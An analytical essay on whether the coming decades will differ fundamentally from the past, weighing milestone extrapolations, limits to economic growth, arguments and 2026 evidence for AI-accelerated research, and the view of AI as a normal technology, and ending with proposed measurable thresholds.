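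A modest decline in average disruptiveness seems likely to me, at least for patents, where both sides' analyses still show one. But the rate of milestones depends on the number of breakthroughs, which the index, as an average, doesn't measure. If the share of disruptive papers halves while the number of papers grows tenfold, there are five times as many disruptive papers. *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023) finds a similar pattern, with the number of highly disruptive patents rising since 1980, particularly in information technology. Even that would be a rise over decades, far slower than the fourfold increase in seven years that the 2029 curve implies. The main analyses on both sides also end around 2010, so they don't cover research since AI began contributing.

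## Why the future may still be unlike the past

The milestone forecasts have failed so far, but that doesn't show that the future will be ordinary. We should go back to the estimate we would have made without them. Suppose a reader put the chance of a fundamentally different future by 2100 at 20 per cent, then raised it to 60 per cent after seeing Kurzweil's chart. On learning that the chart is no use as a forecast, the reader should return to 20 per cent.

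The missing milestones are evidence that great changes aren't arriving every few months, but they hardly bear on whether one very large change is coming. If Modis's list is roughly right, the last two centuries have brought a milestone every few decades, so a future without any great change would be unlike the past.

Four arguments for a different future don't depend on extending the curve. None of them implies weekly milestones.

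### Growth at today's rate has to stop

Holden Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, argues that the economic growth we think of as normal is a brief phase. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. The economy grows by about 2 per cent a year, which doubles it every 35 years.
2. After 8,200 years at that rate, it would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size.
3. Our galaxy probably has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and people couldn't travel beyond it in that time.
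4. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies as large as today's entire world economy.

At 2% a year, the world economy would grow by a factor of 1.02¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁸⁶, over 10,000 years. That is about 10¹⁶ present-day world economies for each atom in our galaxy. Karnofsky concludes that growth must fade (stagnation), speed up until it reaches physical limits (explosion) or end in a disaster (collapse). An explosion would be short, because an economy that doubled every year would reach the limit of one present-day world economy per atom in under 250 years, and one that doubled every month would reach it in about 20 years.

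One could object that economic value can grow without using more matter, since a better novel needs no more paper than a bad one. Karnofsky replies that supporting whole civilizations on single atoms would require a transformation far beyond anything in history, so the future would still be strange. Energy use is harder to separate from the physical world, and he cites a calculation that, if it grew by 2.3 per cent a year, it would equal the sun's output within 1,400 years and that of every star in the galaxy within 2,500. Growth at that rate would have to end sooner, because nobody could reach most of those stars in 2,500 years.

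The argument seems sound to me, but it doesn't show that growth will end within the next few decades. If growth had to end in one of the next 82 centuries, and each was equally likely, the chance of it ending in the coming century would be about 1 per cent. Another estimate uses the rule of thumb that a trend lasts about as long again as it already has. Growth of a few per cent a year is only about 200 years old, so the usual form of this rule gives a one-in-three chance that it will end within a century. The number of atoms in the galaxy gives us no reason to prefer either estimate.

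Growth could also end very gradually. If the growth rate started at 2 per cent and halved every century, the economy would grow about 17-fold before levelling off, and no generation would see a sudden break. Karnofsky's argument is therefore a good reason not to assume that present growth must continue, but it doesn't give us much reason to expect upheaval in our lifetimes.

### One change can be enough

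A single event can change how almost everyone lives, however long it is until the next one. On Korotayev's version of Modis's list, farming did this some 6,000 years before the next milestone, and the steam engine did it 123 years before the milestone that followed. Roughly three in four American workers farmed in 1800, and fewer than one in fifty do today. Farming and the steam engine also separate Hanson's three modes of economic growth.

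If this has happened twice, it could happen again, and the intervals between milestones wouldn't have to keep shrinking first.

But farming and industry look like single changes mainly over long timescales. In 1971 the archaeologist Albert Ammerman and the geneticist Luca Cavalli-Sforza estimated that farming spread across Europe at about one kilometre a year. At that rate, it advanced about 80 kilometres in an eighty-year lifetime. If the next great change is as slow, each year of it may look much like the year before.

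The argument shows only that another such change is possible. Two cases in some 12,000 years are too few to give a useful probability for this century, so a forecast needs a specific candidate for the next change and a reason to think it is close. Most current writers propose AI.

### Machines that do research

Good and Vinge expected machines to design better machines, which would then do the same. In The Technium, Kelly points out that this assumes we are clever enough to start the process. A chimpanzee is far more intelligent than an ant, but it can't build a mind more intelligent than its own. We might be able to build a machine as clever as ourselves, but not one that can make a cleverer successor.

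MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, make a case that requires less. It starts from machines that can do the work of human researchers:

1. More research effort leads to faster technological progress, with diminishing returns.
2. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. AI research effort grows at least 25-fold a year, because running a system of a given ability gets about ten times cheaper each year while the computing power available to run such systems grows 2.5-fold.
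3. AI research effort will probably match the human total within two decades.
4. After that, total effort will grow fast enough to produce a century of progress in less than ten years.

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a century of progress in a decade would take a 600-fold increase in research effort over that decade. A rough calculation gives a similar number. If effort has to grow by 4 per cent a year to keep progress steady, it grows about 50-fold in a century. Doing the same work in a tenth of the time takes a further tenfold increase, for a total of about 500-fold.

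In their cautious scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year once it matches the human total. It therefore grows about ten-million-fold in a decade, which they equate to more than 300 years of progress. To allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, they raise the required increase from about 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. Growth in the cautious scenario is still about 1,000 times greater than that.

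The margin is wide, but these figures come from extrapolating trends that are only a few years old, which is risky for the same reasons as extrapolating from milestones. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect the growth of the largest training runs to hit limits, such as electricity supply, probably within a decade. They give roughly even odds that AI's improvements to its own software would then keep progress accelerating.

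One thought experiment shows how strange a tenfold speedup would be by compressing the century after 1925 into ten years. The first people walk on the moon less than four years after the first nonstop flight across the Pacific. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum. Such a decade could differ from the past in kind as well as in degree, because people would still think and hold elections at their old speed, and events would happen faster than institutions could deal with them.

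The main objection is that thinking can't speed up some parts of research, such as drug trials and experiments in particle physics. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that overall progress is an average across fields, so fast progress in mathematics and computer science can make up for slow progress elsewhere. Whether it does depends on what we measure. Suppose half of all research becomes 19 times faster and the rest doesn't change. The average speed is then ten times higher, but a new medicine that needs equal amounts of both kinds of work would arrive less than twice as fast, because the slow half would take as long as before. Most of the milestones on Modis's list changed daily life through factories, fields, hospitals and armies, so the calculation for the medicine is probably the better guide to milestones.

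### What AI research looked like in 2026

The most direct evidence that machines can do research comes from AI companies, whose researchers now hand much of their work to *agents*, AI programs that carry out tasks of many steps. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report of 18 November, estimates how often these agents complete a task without help. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the results:

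| Time the task would take a person | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These are large gains for seven months, but researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, and better choices may explain part of the gains. Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents fail at 75 per cent of complex tasks in writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model.

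OpenAI published an earlier report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), on 6 September. In the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents produced. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottleneck. It also expects computing power to matter more as other limits ease.

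Completing tasks is not the same as making progress, so outside measurements of progress are valuable. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed so far. According to The Rundown AI, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, and that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase.

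In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that that number ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes models from other companies. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check that conclusion.

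In October, OpenAI's agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days for each researcher's day. If an agent's hour were worth as much as a person's, research effort would have risen almost sevenfold. Another company's figure for the speed-up in research is only about two. Figures from different companies can be compared only loosely, but the gap suggests that agent hours are worth much less than human hours so far, or that something other than labour is holding research back.

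The need to check results may limit the pace of progress. OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October. The next day, according to The Rundown AI, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Computers can check formal proofs very quickly, but no similar method exists for checking a theory of ageing or a plan for a factory.

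Observers draw very different conclusions from these figures. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a simple extrapolation puts full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems develop their successors without people, less than a year away. One chart behind such forecasts shows the share of Anthropic's AI research that its model Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision. This share rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. But it can't go above 100 per cent, and the early part of the curve doesn't show where it will level off.

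Naam (2026) thinks, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that the benchmarks are misleading. Extrapolating from benchmark scores implies that by September the best systems could complete tasks of about 27 hours with 80 per cent reliability. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the roughly 12 minutes that OpenAI's records of real work support. However, an 80 per cent success rate is a demanding standard for research, and Naam discusses the objection that some of the tasks may have been impossible.

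The 2026 evidence supports the view that AI research has sped up, especially where a computer can quickly check whether an attempt succeeded. It is much less informative about medicine, energy or manufacturing, where MacAskill and Moorhouse's century of progress would also have to happen.

### Ten times faster is not every few days

Even if MacAskill and Moorhouse are right, milestones would not come weekly. The table divides two recent intervals on Modis's lists by various speed-ups. One is the 28 years between the internet and AI, and the other is the 45 years between the transistor and the internet:

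| Speed-up | Starting from 28 years | Starting from 45 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times | 15 years | 24 years |
| 10 times | 2.8 years | 4.5 years |
| 30 times | 11 months | 18 months |
| 100 times | 3.4 months | 5.4 months |
| 1,000 times | 10 days | 16 days |
| 1,700 times | 6 days | 10 days |
| 2,700 times | 4 days | 6 days |

The first row applies METR's estimate to all great changes, which is generous because METR measured only the improvement of AI models. The second row uses a century of progress in a decade, and the third uses the 300 years of progress in MacAskill and Moorhouse's cautious scenario. Progress would have to be at least 170 times faster than a century in a decade to produce one milestone every six days.

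Even a milestone every three or four years would be extraordinary, because a child would see four or five changes on the scale of the internet before leaving school. So even if a forecast is very wrong about the interval, it can still be roughly right that life will become hard to recognise.

### A slowdown would be new too

Modis and Korotayev reject the explosion, but neither expects the future to resemble the recent past, because both think a very long acceleration is ending. On Modis's 2012 list, every interval after the invention of farming is shorter than the one before. If he is right that the intervals will start to lengthen later this century, that will reverse a pattern at least ten thousand years old.

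When the economy doubles every 35 years, most people can gain without anyone else losing. In a stagnant future, as Karnofsky describes it, people would argue over how to divide a fixed amount of resources. Pensions and public debts would be harder to pay, because governments usually assume that future taxpayers will be richer. The population would also be old, and perhaps shrinking by choice.

Output per person hardly grew for most of history before about 1800, though, so a stagnant economy would be new only in being combined with wealth, long lives and small families. And if Garfinkel is right that growth jumped only once, there is no very long acceleration to end.

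Modis's slowdown would also be mild for anyone living through it, so of the four arguments it gives the weakest reason to expect a future that feels different. His latest forecast puts the next two milestones in about 2051 and 2088. Someone born in 2010 who lived to 80 would see both, as well as the AI milestone of 2023. No milestone on his 2012 list falls between 1777 and 1900, so someone born in 1780 who lived as long would have seen none. On this forecast the slowing is new, but the pace stays close to the fastest in history.

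### A change that nobody notices

Kelly expects a profound change, though he rejects the singularity that people see in the charts. In The Technium, he argues that people going through such a transition can't perceive it, because they can recognise the new state only once they have reached it. He repeats a friend's story about cavemen around a fire. One announces that they are all talking, using *words*, and another asks whether he has been drinking again. Kelly expects life to seem ordinary throughout the next hundred years while its underlying rules change.

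In the Turing test, a machine tries to pass for a human in written conversation. For decades people treated success as a landmark, but OpenAI recalls in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that daily life carried on when machines passed the popular version of the test.

But people have noticed some great changes while they were happening. In 1898 Wallace praised his century for its railways and telephones, and in August 1945 newspaper readers around the world learned within a day that the atomic age had begun. Kelly's idea works best for changes that take many generations, such as language or the spread of farming. If a century of progress took ten years, people would remember the world before it.

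His view is also weak as a forecast, because if a great transition feels ordinary to people living through it, an ordinary-feeling decade is not evidence for or against one. We need measurements that don't depend on how life feels to find out whether a transition is under way.

### The case for AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world as electricity did, over decades and under human control. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they count even transformative inventions like electricity and the internet as "normal". They reject the picture of AI as a separate, highly autonomous species that might become superintelligent.

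They separate several steps that people often treat as one. Researchers develop a new method, companies turn it into useful products, and then people and organisations change how they work to use them. The first step can be very fast without speeding up the last. Narayanan gave an example in a 2025 conversation reported by O'Reilly. ChatGPT's more capable reasoning models were available, but most people had not changed their habits to use them. By Sam Altman's own account, fewer than 1 per cent of free users and fewer than 7 per cent of paying users had been using these models on a given day.

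Narayanan applies the same reasoning to the 2026 evidence, including Anthropic's chart of how much research Claude leads. He argues that delegating tasks doesn't automate a whole process, and that automating a process doesn't guarantee faster progress. His main precedent is software, where many companies now let AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers and release products only moderately faster. He expects AI to take over any work that people can specify as a task, leaving them the work between tasks, which is hard to define but still essential. On Anthropic's scale, the share of research at the highest level of automation was still zero.

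He adds that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse if everyone uses similar models and ends up with similar ideas. The general slowdown is less certain than he suggests, given the dispute over disruptive science. But the distinction between individual productivity and the progress of science as a whole matters here, because OpenAI's task counts measure individual productivity.

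This is the best available argument against a century in a decade. It rests on a long record of slow adoption and explains why impressive demonstrations so often have modest effects at first. Its weak point is that people had to adapt every earlier technology to new uses, whereas AI might eventually do much of that work itself. Narayanan told O'Reilly that he didn't expect recursive self-improvement to be an exception to the usual pattern. Narayanan (2026) is more guarded in *What will be left for us to work on?*, where he defends the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity" and gives recursive self-improvement as an example of what might cause one.

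The two sides also disagree less about the size of the change than their language suggests. In slides for the talk *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan predicts that for workers "everything will change yet mostly stay the same". If AI matters as much as electricity, it will change how billions of people live, which may already be enough for the one-change argument. The two sides disagree mainly about whether this will take years or decades, and whether people will stay in charge.

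### What would count as a change in kind

A critic could say that "unlike the past" is too vague to test. Every century differs from the one before, so a forecaster who waits long enough can always claim success. The forecast that the future will be like the past has the same problem. In *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum asks what "normal" can mean if it includes machines that eventually replace people in much of their work, which would go beyond even the industrial revolution. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* concedes that contradictory worldviews can each seem true by definition to the people who hold them.

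The charge is fair, but we can meet it by choosing measurements in advance and setting thresholds well outside the historical range. The Turing test suggests choosing effects on the world over feats by machines. These thresholds are only suggestions, and others would do as well if people agreed on them beforehand:

| Measure | Record so far | Sign of a change in kind |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of world output | At most about 7% in a year | Over 10% a year for ten years |
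| Long-run growth | Positive over every generation since about 1800 | None for thirty years |
| Pay for work as a share of world income | More than half | Less than a quarter |
| Time from discovering a drug to approving it | Usually ten years or more | Usually under two years |
| AI research without human direction | None on Anthropic's scale | Most of it, with no loss of pace |
| World population | No known fall of a quarter within ten years | A fall of that size |

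Together, the rows cover Karnofsky's explosion, stagnation and collapse. They also cover slow-moving parts of life, such as medicine and wages, where Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to meet the most resistance. The row on AI research measures what machines can do, but it belongs in the table because Narayanan thinks his framework might fail if that research became a closed loop.

MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that AI would probably match human research effort within two decades and then produce a century of progress in the decade after that. That forecast will have failed if growth, wages and drug approvals are all still within their historical ranges in 2055. If several of these measures pass their thresholds in the 2030s, it will be much harder to argue that AI is a normal technology.
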